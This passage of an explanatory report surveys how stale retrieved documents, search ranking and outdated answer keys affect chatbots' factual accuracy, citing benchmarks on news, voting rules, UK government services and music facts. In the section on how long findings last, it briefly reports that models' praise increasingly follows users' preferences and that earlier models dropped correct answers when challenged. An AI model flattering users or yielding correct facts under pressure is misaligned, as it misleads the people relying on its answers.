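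The researchers first asked each question without a document, then again with the outdated one. "Poisoning" here doesn't imply that anyone meant to deceive the model. The poisoning rate is:

answers that were correct without the document but not with it ÷ answers that were correct without it

If a model answers 50 of 87 questions correctly by itself, then gets 20 of those 50 wrong when given outdated documents, the rate is 40 percent. This excludes the 37 questions it couldn't answer by itself.

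The neutral prompt presented the document as retrieved documentation from a certain year, with no advice on how to use it. The other prompt instructed the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The table gives the poisoning rates for two small open models.

| Field | Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow | Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow |
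|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 37% | 75% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

The study's main result comes from the medical test, where the instruction made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none. In the other three fields, the instruction came with a label calling the document "most current". The label probably matters little there, because in the medical test it had no detectable effect once the model had been told to follow the document.

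When the researchers supplied the current medical documents instead, no correct answer became wrong, and the six open models tested corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had not got right unaided. So the models used documents readily, whether or not the content still applied. Because the models were instructed to follow the document in this test, its results are comparable to the 66 and 75 percent figures, not to the 30 and 37 percent found with the neutral instruction.

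Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers (91 percent) but only 7 of 42 in software (17 percent), the highest and lowest rates among four open models. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, correctly answered at least 92 percent of the questions in every field on its own. When given an outdated document, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89 percent), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. These samples are small, but the gap between medicine and the other fields is too wide to be chance. The study doesn't establish what causes the gap, and the 89 percent loss in medicine is not GPT-5.5's rate for facts in general.

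Recognising that a document is old did not reliably protect a model either. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the same outdated recommendations, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

### Changing only the date of the question

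The current and outdated documents recommend different things, so comparing them can't show whether a model takes time into account. A second experiment therefore changed only the date and kept the document, the wording and the two answer options the same. The researchers chose 50 reversals for which official sources give the date when the old rule stopped applying. They asked each question twice, once as of a date when the old rule still applied and once as of a later date. A model made a correct switch if it chose the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

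When given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. The researchers then added an explicit statement of when the old rule stopped applying, written as either a sentence or a small table. Qwen switched correctly in all 50 cases with either format, while Llama did so in 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The smaller versions of both models improved much less. Between the earlier and later dates, the share of old answers fell by 18 to 42 percentage points with the statement and by 4 to 6 points without it.

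The poor result with dates alone is partly due to the task, which doesn't provide enough information. If a document from 2015 recommends a treatment and the question is about 2024, the two dates don't show whether the recommendation changed in between. The model would have to remember when the change happened, and Guan and colleagues found in the medical tests described earlier that models rarely do. With the explicit statement, the model only has to compare two dates.

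The large models apparently solved it this way. For 20 questions per model, the researchers took the model's internal numbers for the earlier question date and copied them into a run with the later date. This shifted the model's preference almost entirely back to the old answer. Doing the same for the document's date had almost no effect. The parts of the model that produced the shift also helped it compare ordinary dates and numbers.

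For the magazine page, the equivalent would be a note that the total of four applied until 9 May 2026. A capable model could use such a note, but somebody would have to write it, and that person could correct the page instead.

### Ranking pages by date

Another approach is to keep stale documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, which gave each document a score:

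score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document mentions replacing earlier guidance

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. A document from the newest year with a similarity of 0.6 therefore scores 0.8, while one from the oldest year with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45.

The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were accurate, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone. The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, and the smallest of the four reductions could be due to chance. With the re-ranker, the rates were still 53 to 61 percent. These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier poisoning rates, because they appear to count all questions, including those a model would have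 got wrong without any document.

The benefit depended on correct dates. When the researchers removed the dates, the results ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 1.1. When they supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. A website could mislead such a re-ranker by changing the date on an old article whenever it updates the page design.

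In this test the correct document was also the newest, so the results can't show how much a preference for new pages harms accuracy when an older one is right. Two other studies did find a drawback. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a search engine over current and past versions of Wikipedia articles for *HOH*, a benchmark presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. Without adjusting for date, a current page appeared in the top five results for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. Ranking older pages lower cut the outdated figure to 50 percent, but it also cut the current figure to 70 percent. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes that sorting by date can make results less relevant, which likely explains the drop.

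*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared re-rankers on changing and stable facts, using a ranking score that reaches 100 when the useful passages always come first. A standard re-ranker scored 62 on changing facts and 61 on stable ones. A method that added a recency score reached 78 on changing facts but only 40 on stable ones.

This trade-off isn't inevitable. An and colleagues also searched for better instructions for a re-ranker based on a language model. With one set, the re-ranker scored 78 on changing facts and 61 on stable ones. A re-ranker that uses dates only when they matter is therefore safer than a fixed bonus for new pages, at least when the dates it receives are accurate.

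### Old and new pages together

In their main experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave the model only one document. A real search usually returns several pages, and a current page among them might prevent the error.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how models answer when given outdated passages. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, generated 96,124 questions from them and used 10,000 in their tests. They gave each model a passage with the current answer and either an irrelevant passage or an outdated one. In the prompt, they included today's date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the latest information. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero.

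| Passages supplied | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and irrelevant | 89 | 86 | 76 |
| Current and outdated, more relevant first | 73 | 51 | 34 |
| Current and outdated, newer first | 84 | 56 | 8 |
| Current and outdated, older first | 61 | 45 | 62 |

Adding a current passage helped, but it didn't fully offset the effect of the outdated one. The order of the passages also mattered. The Llama models did best when the newer passage came first, whereas Qwen did much better when it came last. A chatbot maker who tuned the order for one model could therefore get worse answers after switching to another.

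These three models date from 2024, and the test has a design flaw. Hu and colleagues point out that nearly all of its misleading passages are older than the correct one, so a model could score well by always picking the newest. The test includes few cases like the republished Grammy record. The three models did badly even on this simpler task.

Newer models are much better at avoiding outdated answers when they are given both an old and a new version of a page. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 128 pairs of older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia page, each labeled with the date of its last edit. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 gave only the old answer in 1.2 to 2.3 percent of replies, compared with 13 to 21 percent without the pages.

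The same study found that collection dates can mislead weaker models. Search software may record a collection date, the day it fetched a copy of a page, but a recently fetched copy can still contain old content. Oh and colleagues gave one version of each page a collection date matching the date of the question, and gave the other version the following day's date. They then swapped the two dates, leaving the text and the edit dates unchanged. When the older version had the matching date, five open models gave the correct answer less often, by 38 to 51 percentage points on a larger set of 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77 to 28 percent. Instructing the models to ignore the collection date barely helped.

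The swap changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on the Wikipedia pages by at most 2.3 points. Reasoning before answering may explain part of the difference. It cut the accuracy loss for one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 30 points to 11, although another open model that reasons still lost 52 points.

### Live searches

Real search results are messier than two versions of one page with reliable edit dates. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. Using its normal web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, correctly answered 93.5 percent of the direct questions it didn't decline.

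Luna made one of its mistakes on 8 August 2026, when the researchers asked it to check the statement that Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search, which returned 18 results, and opened none of them. It confirmed the statement and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

In a controlled version, Luna and six open-model set-ups received the same ten results for each question and could choose which to open. When models answered using only the short extracts in the results list, 6.4 percent of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent when they opened and cited a page. Some of that gap may be because the weakest model relied on extracts most often. But direct access to the page also helped. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page in the results, and none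 when the researchers gave it the page.

The 6.4 percent figure doesn't measure how often an old page caused an outdated answer. All 225 facts changed after the models' training cutoffs, so many of the outdated answers may have come from training data instead.

Hu and colleagues studied what caused errors in live searches on harder questions, some written to defeat leading models. GPT-5.4 got 70 percent right with search. For each failure, the researchers reran the model with only the pages it needed. If it then succeeded, but failed when they added back the other search results, they classed the failure as distraction. Distraction was the main cause of errors for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models often had the right page but were misled by another. The misleading pages included outdated ones and ones that answered a slightly different question.

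The objection to the single-document test is therefore largely right about well-covered facts. When an old and a new page appear together with accurate dates, the best recent models seldom use the old one, and poisoning rates of 66 or 89 percent greatly overstate the risk. The risk remains when the stale document is the only one the model receives, and GPT-5.5 is the newest model tested this way. Receiving only a stale document is probably uncommon on the open web for facts that a model recalls well, since such facts tend to appear on many pages. It is more likely when a chatbot searches a fixed collection, such as a company's manuals, where an old policy may be the only match and the model may have standing instructions to follow whatever it finds.

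## How reliable factual answers are in repeated tests

A chatbot's answer depends on its memory, chance, its search and the pages it finds. Several organisations have measured the combined effect by asking chatbots factual questions and marking the answers. Their headline rates of faulty answers range from about 5 to 45 percent, largely because the tests cover different subjects and count different things as faults.

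### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is a rare test of how answers vary from day to day. The charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks, or about 70 times per question for each model. It tested five models, according to a trade news item, Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. For this first report, Full Fact's staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

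The staff wrote a benchmark answer for each question and judged the chatbots on five criteria:

- factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly
- transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be old
- consistency: whether the same question gets materially the same answer over time and in different wordings
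- civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different ones. A handful of answers were clearly inconsistent, including one in which the chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

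Asking a chatbot the same question every day catches errors that a single test could miss. If it answers wrongly on seven days out of 70, a test on one randomly chosen day has a 90 percent chance of recording a right answer. The pattern over time also hints at the cause. Wrong answers scattered among right ones suggest random variation. If a chatbot says "four albums" every day until 12 May and "five" every day afterwards, a source or the model has probably changed.

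A correct update shouldn't count as an inconsistency, so Full Fact has to revise its benchmark answers whenever a fact changes.

Because the report covers only 22 questions, it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen across everything people ask.

### News questions in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a test in more languages but with only one round of questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity 30 core questions about the news. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so the wording differed slightly from what an ordinary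 user would type.

Journalists rated 2,709 chatbot answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. They found that 45 percent of the answers had a significant problem in at least one of these areas. Significant sourcing problems, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent.

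Gemini also raised the overall rate substantially. It had a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34 percent.

The accuracy figure combines invented details with outdated information, so it doesn't show which was more common. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account by DW, the German broadcaster that took part, describes one outdated answer that named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

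The results varied widely by subject. The table shows the share of answers to six of the questions that had a significant problem other than sourcing.

| Question | Share with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
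| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The chatbots did about five times worse on the death toll of a recent earthquake, which changes quickly, than on the number of World Cup hosts. The question about Orbán is hard for a different reason, since it calls for judgment and careful attribution. The 18 percent for Türkiye may include correct answers whose lack of context counted as a significant problem, so the share that got its membership wrong may be lower.

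In February 2025, the BBC published a similar test that it had run on its own. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in that test to 37 percent in the second round. The second round used the chatbots' free versions, which seems to be a change from the first, so the drop is a rough measure of progress.

Chatbots may have difficulty with news in other languages partly because of the sources they use. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), tested six chatbots on current stories from six regional BBC services. The chatbots did worse in Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most. An English-language page may give a different figure from the local report the question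 was based on.

Chatbots did better in a later test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), published in August, reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not passing on falsehoods. The AI-written summaries above search results did worse. This doesn't show that chatbots had become reliable on news in general, because rejecting a falsehood that fact checkers have already rebutted is easier than getting this morning's death toll right.

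### Voting rules before the US midterms

Voting deadlines change, and getting one wrong has real consequences. Before the November 2026 elections, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as questions and repeated them across 63 closely fought races. By late October they had 151,872 answers with about ten citations each, so the answers were largely based on searches.

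Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of sampled answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9 percent of the answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates varied more by service than by question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven services, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent.

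In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Gardner doesn't give the size of the marked sample. This gap matters because the precision of the percentages depends on the size of that sample, not on the total of 151,872 answers.

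When asked voting questions in Spanish, the services refused, failed or returned nothing 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

### Questions about government services

Rules about benefits, taxes and immigration change often too, and in the UK one official website, gov.uk, covers most of them. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used it to build a test called CitizenQuery-UK. They collected 2,781 of its pages, and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote questions and expected answers from each page, producing 22,066 pairs. The questions imitate the style of people seeking advice on online forums, and each has an imagined asker with an age, an income and a home region. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs twice, less than half a percent of the total.

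The team then measured how accurate 11 models were, how often they declined to answer, and how long their answers were. They scored accuracy with an adapted version of FActScore, which checks the claims in an answer against a reference collection. An answer with some right and some wrong claims gets partial credit, but a true claim can lose marks if nothing on gov.uk supports it.

The models were generally accurate, and smaller ones often did about as well as larger, more expensive ones. The models rarely declined to answer. Their main weakness was that scores varied widely, with a long tail of poor answers. You can't see this variation in an average score. A model that scores 90 percent could make a small mistake in every answer, or it could give nine perfect answers and one that is entirely wrong. The second model is more dangerous to someone claiming a benefit, who can't tell which answer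 is wrong.

The Open Data Institute, the British research body behind the project, reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. It also reports that Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Full Fact found the same kind of error when chatbots applied one nation's rules to the whole UK.

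The researchers also tried instructing the models to be brief. Accuracy fell, so a short answer isn't necessarily a more careful one.

### Fresh questions for models that search

A chatbot with search can answer a news question correctly from memory or from a page it finds, and the tests of news and voting don't show which it did. *LiveNewsBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this by asking about events too recent to be in the models' training data. Software writes the questions from new articles, and people have verified some of them. *LiveNewsBench* describes the questions as deliberately difficult, requiring several searches, visits to pages and some reasoning.

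Such questions are useful only for a short time. A question about an event in April 2026 tests whether a model with a December 2025 cutoff can search, but a model with a June 2026 cutoff may have learned the answer in training. The makers therefore keep adding new questions, so scores from two editions are hard to compare. A lower score could come from harder news rather than a worse model. A low score also doesn't mean that a chatbot would often fail an easy question, such as how many albums a band has made.

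### Why the figures can't be averaged

Averaging the 45 percent from the news test and the 13.9 percent from the voting test would not give a meaningful overall error rate for chatbots.

Different tests can correctly reach different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a chatbot says on 20 May that the band has made five albums, which is right, but cites the old magazine page, which lists four. The voting researchers would find no outdated or inaccurate fact in the answer. The broadcasters' journalists could record a significant problem because the source doesn't support the claim. Full Fact could rate the answer well for factuality and timeliness but poorly for transparency.

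The same set of answers can give different failure rates, depending on which problems are counted. The journalists in the EBU study found a problem of some kind in 81 percent of answers, a significant problem in 45 percent and a significant accuracy problem in 20 percent. Across all the election questions, not only those about how to vote, Gardner reports a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers, and a clear error or a misleading claim in 10.9 percent.

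Studies also treat refusals differently, which makes their results harder to compare. The EBU left refusals out, but this had little effect because the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. CitizenQuery-UK measures them separately. In the Spanish voting test, a third of the questions got no answer, so the treatment of refusals could greatly change the result.

The choice of questions affects the results at least as much. A news test made up of questions like the one about World Cup hosts would have had a total well below 45 percent. Some tests favor questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong. Full Fact chose the questions in its earlier trial because false claims were already circulating online, and *Humanity's First Exam* kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. CitizenQuery-UK instead covers its subject page by page, regardless of difficulty.

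Search results greatly improved GPT-4's answers in *FreshLLMs*, so a test of a chatbot's memory alone is a poor guide to its accuracy when it can search, and vice versa.

Rankings don't carry over reliably from one test to another either. Copilot and ChatGPT were almost level in the news test, but Copilot was wrong two and a half times as often as ChatGPT on voting. Perplexity did best in both the news test and *Can you trust AI?*, a test by the British consumer group Which? ChatGPT had the second-lowest score in the Which? test. Chatbots are only worth comparing when they answered the same questions at the same time under the same rules, and even then the results apply only to the subject tested.

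### When the answer key is out of date

The answer key for a factual test can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test from 2023 that asks for the world's most populous country. The key lists China, but the right answer is now India, so a model that answers correctly loses a mark.

An outdated answer key can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a test has ten questions about changing facts, and three answers in the key are now out of date. A newer model that gives all ten current answers would score seven, while an older model that gives the ten answers in the key would score ten.

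| | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to the key | 7 | 10 |
| Right today | 10 | 7 |
| Current answers marked wrong | 3 | 0 |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues define three measures for this, all calculated only on questions whose answers can change:

- The dataset drift score is the share of answers in the key that are out of date, here 3 in 10, or 30 percent.
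- The evaluation misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong. It is 30 percent for the newer model and zero for the older one.
- The temporal alignment gap is the model's accuracy today minus its accuracy according to the key. It is +30 points for the newer model and −30 for the older one.

To apply these to real tests, the researchers took five widely used collections of questions and had a language model pick out the questions whose answers change over time. Software then looked up the current answers on Wikipedia and the wider web. The researchers tested eight small or inexpensive models released between July 2023 and September 2024.

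| Collection | Released | Share of changing answers out of date by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

On 8 to 24 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the collection, up-to-date answers were marked wrong because they didn't match the answer key. A model that scores 70 percent on such a test could therefore be right considerably more often.

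The exact numbers may be unreliable. When people checked a sample of the looked-up answers, only about 90 percent matched the evidence, so some "outdated" answer keys may be correct. The 64 percent for BoolQ is especially hard to believe. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so most of the changing answers would have had to flip since 2019, yet Natural Questions, released two months later, changed far less. GPT-4o-mini had some of the highest misleading rates, and on Natural Questions it reportedly gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key. That suspiciously good result may be partly because the same model had extracted the current answers from the web pages.

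The China example alone shows that an answer key can penalise a correct answer, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on these details. Majithia and colleagues warn that CitizenQuery-UK's answers will also become outdated as government policies change, and the Open Data Institute plans to refresh them regularly.

### How long findings about chatbots last

Results also go out of date because the models change. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly this happens by repeating the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect was left.

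By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44 percent) had expired and 17 (34 percent) had weakened. Eight had persisted and three had become stronger. Most of the findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

Two of the expired findings concern errors people still commonly associate with chatbots. The first is inventing references. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55 percent of the works it cited didn't exist. Given the same requests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. The second error is abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. Because that finding has also expired, the "Are you sure?" studies from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to the newest models.

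The finding about invented references could be labelled expired even if 11 percent of references, a fifth of 55 percent, were still invented. The label also describes the trend across models, so an individual model may still have the problem. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that the best models now invent no references or almost none. Some related problems have only weakened, including false answers in specialised fields and invented names of software packages. One of the three stronger findings is that models' praise follows the user's preferences, so models may have become better at defending a fact without becoming less flattering.

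People can also keep encountering an error after the best models have nearly stopped making it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Researchers wrote those papers with earlier models, but the references will remain in the literature, where chatbots can find them.

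The 50 findings were famous, so the results probably look better than they would for a random selection. A well-known failure, such as miscounting the letters in a word, is an obvious thing for companies to fix, so less famous failures may last longer.

Academic publishing adds a further delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the typical model was 474 days old when the results came out. In 2026, 69 percent of the publications covered models at least a year old. Turner cites as an example an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

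Outdated answer keys and tests of older models both tend to make today's chatbots look worse than they are, but current chatbots still make mistakes. The voting test used the services available in October 2026 and found an outdated or inaccurate fact in about one answer in seven. Better training can stop a model from inventing references, but every new model still has a training cutoff, and voting deadlines keep changing after it.

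*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends naming the tested system and dating each claim. The EBU's data can no longer support the present-tense claim that "chatbots make serious factual errors in 20 percent of answers." A version that will stay true is "In May and June 2025, journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20 percent of answers from the free versions of four chatbots."

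## Answers to questions about music

Questions about music are a hard test for chatbots because they mix fixed facts, such as who wrote a song, with facts that can change every week, such as how long it has been at number one.

### Six kinds of musical question

Some facts about music never change, but a chatbot can still get them wrong. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and released it as a single in 1974. Whitney Houston's 1992 recording is better known, so a lot of text connects the song with her, and a chatbot may name her as the writer. A chatbot is more likely to invent a name when the song is obscure and appears only once or twice in its training data.

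Lorde, a singer from New Zealand, had released four studio albums by the end of 2025: *Pure Heroine*, *Melodrama*, *Solar Power* and *Virgin*. Lists of albums and awards grow but rarely shrink, so an outdated count is almost always too low. If a chatbot's number is too high, the cause is probably something else, such as an invented item or a source that also counts live albums. A few lists do shrink. In 1990 the organisers of the Grammys took back an award from the pop duo Milli Vanilli, who hadn't sung on their own record, so an older source would credit them with one too many.

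Stream counts and weeks on a chart are running totals, which change faster. By January 2025, Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You" had spent 18 weeks at the top of the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. The song returns every winter, so its total stays the same for most of the year and can then rise weekly in December. A page that gives the total may stay accurate for months if it was written in July, but may be wrong within a week if it was written in mid-December. Chatbots can also confuse two totals, such as weeks at number one and weeks anywhere on the chart.

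Songwriting credits and attributions can change long after a recording comes out. When the Verve released "Bitter Sweet Symphony" in 1997, the credits included Mick Jagger and Keith Richards of the Rolling Stones because of a dispute over a sample. In 2019 Jagger and Richards gave their credit to Richard Ashcroft, the Verve's singer, so a chatbot that still lists them as writers is out of date. By contrast, the old attribution of the *Trumpet Voluntary* to Purcell was always wrong.

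Other answers depend on the version of a song. The Beatles recorded "Love Me Do" several times in 1962. Ringo Starr plays drums on the original British single, and a session musician, Andy White, plays them on the album *Please Please Me*. If a chatbot names Starr one day and White the next, each answer is right for one recording. Length and key also vary between versions, since record companies shorten tracks for singles and singers change the key to suit their voices. Chatbots typically go wrong by combining details from two versions, such as the drummer from one and the length of the other.

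Genre is a matter of judgment. In March 2019 Billboard removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its country chart, saying it didn't have enough elements of current country music. Later that year the Country Music Association gave an award to the remix with Billy Ray Cyrus. A chatbot that simply answers "country" or "not country" presents one side of a disagreement as a fact, and a grader couldn't fairly mark either answer wrong.

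Shared names can cause errors in all six kinds. Two men called Bill Evans played with Miles Davis. One was the pianist on *Kind of Blue* (1959), who died in September 1980, and the other is a saxophonist who played on *The Man with the Horn* (1981). A chatbot that merges them could write a biography in which every sentence is true of one of the men, but the pianist makes a record after his death. The error is hard to spot because a user who checks any single detail will find a source for it.

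### How music databases change

Volunteers maintain three of the main sources for such facts: MusicBrainz, Discogs and Wikipedia. Each has its own rules for making changes.

MusicBrainz is a free database run by a nonprofit foundation. Most additions take effect at once, but a riskier change, such as merging two artists, stays open for about a week while other volunteers vote on it. If nobody votes, the change goes through. Discogs, a catalogue of music releases with a marketplace, asks contributors to describe the copy they have in front of them. New entries appear immediately, and other users correct or rate them.

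Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the changes appear immediately. Editors are supposed to cite published sources for their claims, and others can undo a change that has none. A drummer who corrects an article from memory may therefore see the correction undone.

Under these rules, sources can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. A Discogs entry for a 1997 copy of "Bitter Sweet Symphony" should list the credits printed on that copy, including Jagger and Richards, while a Wikipedia article about the song should explain that Ashcroft now has the sole credit. MusicBrainz separates a song from each recording of it, so it can list both drummers on "Love Me Do" without contradiction. If a search gives the model only a short extract, the extract may not specify which recording it describes.

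The databases also distinguish between people with the same name. MusicBrainz adds a short description to each, and Discogs adds a number. These labels help only if whoever copies the data keeps them.

Many other services copy data from MusicBrainz. For example, *Two Views, One Voice* (Yoo and Yoo, 2026) describes a music recommender with a catalogue of 47,071 tracks, 82 percent of which have details such as release, label and country taken from MusicBrainz. Correcting an entry in MusicBrainz doesn't change existing copies. If two websites agree, they may have copied the same entry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

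### Testing memory and search on musicians

In *ArtistMus*, Kwon, Doh and Nam (2025) measured how much searching helps with questions about musicians. They first built MusWikiDB, a searchable collection of 3.2 million short passages from about 144,000 music-related Wikipedia pages. They found these pages by following links up to three steps away from seven general pages on subjects such as instruments and genres.

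The researchers then chose 500 artists from 163 countries or regions, favouring places and genres that usually get little coverage. GPT-4o used a section of each artist's Wikipedia page to write two multiple-choice questions about the artist, and people checked the final 1,000. The factual questions cover details such as names, dates and, in one case, the vocal range of the Swedish singer Robyn (soprano). The contextual questions cover developments or connections, such as how Robyn's approach to music changed while she was writing the album *Honey*.

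Each model answered from memory, then with four passages that a keyword search had found, and finally with passages that a re-ranker had selected. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Factual, memory | Factual, search | Factual, search and re-ranking | Contextual, memory | Contextual, search and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
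| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.0 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 91.8 |

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, rose from 35.0 to 91.8 percent on the factual questions. The true gain is even larger than these scores suggest, because each question has four options and a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then:

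score = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

By this estimate, Qwen could give about 13 percent of the answers from memory and about 89 percent with search and re-ranking. GPT-4o, the larger model, could give about 57 percent from memory, far fewer than Qwen could with search.

Training a model on similar questions was far less effective than search. After Kwon and colleagues trained Llama on 8,000 questions and answers from the same collection, it scored only 1.8 points higher on factual questions answered from memory and 9.2 points lower on contextual ones. Search alone added 46.4 points on the factual questions.

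The contextual scores changed much less, and Gemini's fell slightly. The researchers conclude that models already reason well enough and mainly lack facts. Another likely reason for the small change is that many of these questions are easy to guess. The question about *Honey* says "according to the text", yet models usually answered such questions correctly without seeing any text. Three of the four options for Robyn describe a return to an earlier style or a move towards mainstream hits. The correct one describes hypnotic music without a traditional structure, and it is the only option that sounds like a change of approach. A high contextual score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows much about the artist.

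#### When the collection may lack the answer

GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages that are also in MusWikiDB, so there is nearly always a passage with the answer for the search to find. Real questions may not have one. A harder test is TrustMus, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions that other researchers based on the music encyclopedia *The Grove Dictionary Online*. One question is about when Amalarius of Metz died (around 850), and another is about when Adolph Martin Schlesinger founded a music publishing house (April 1810).

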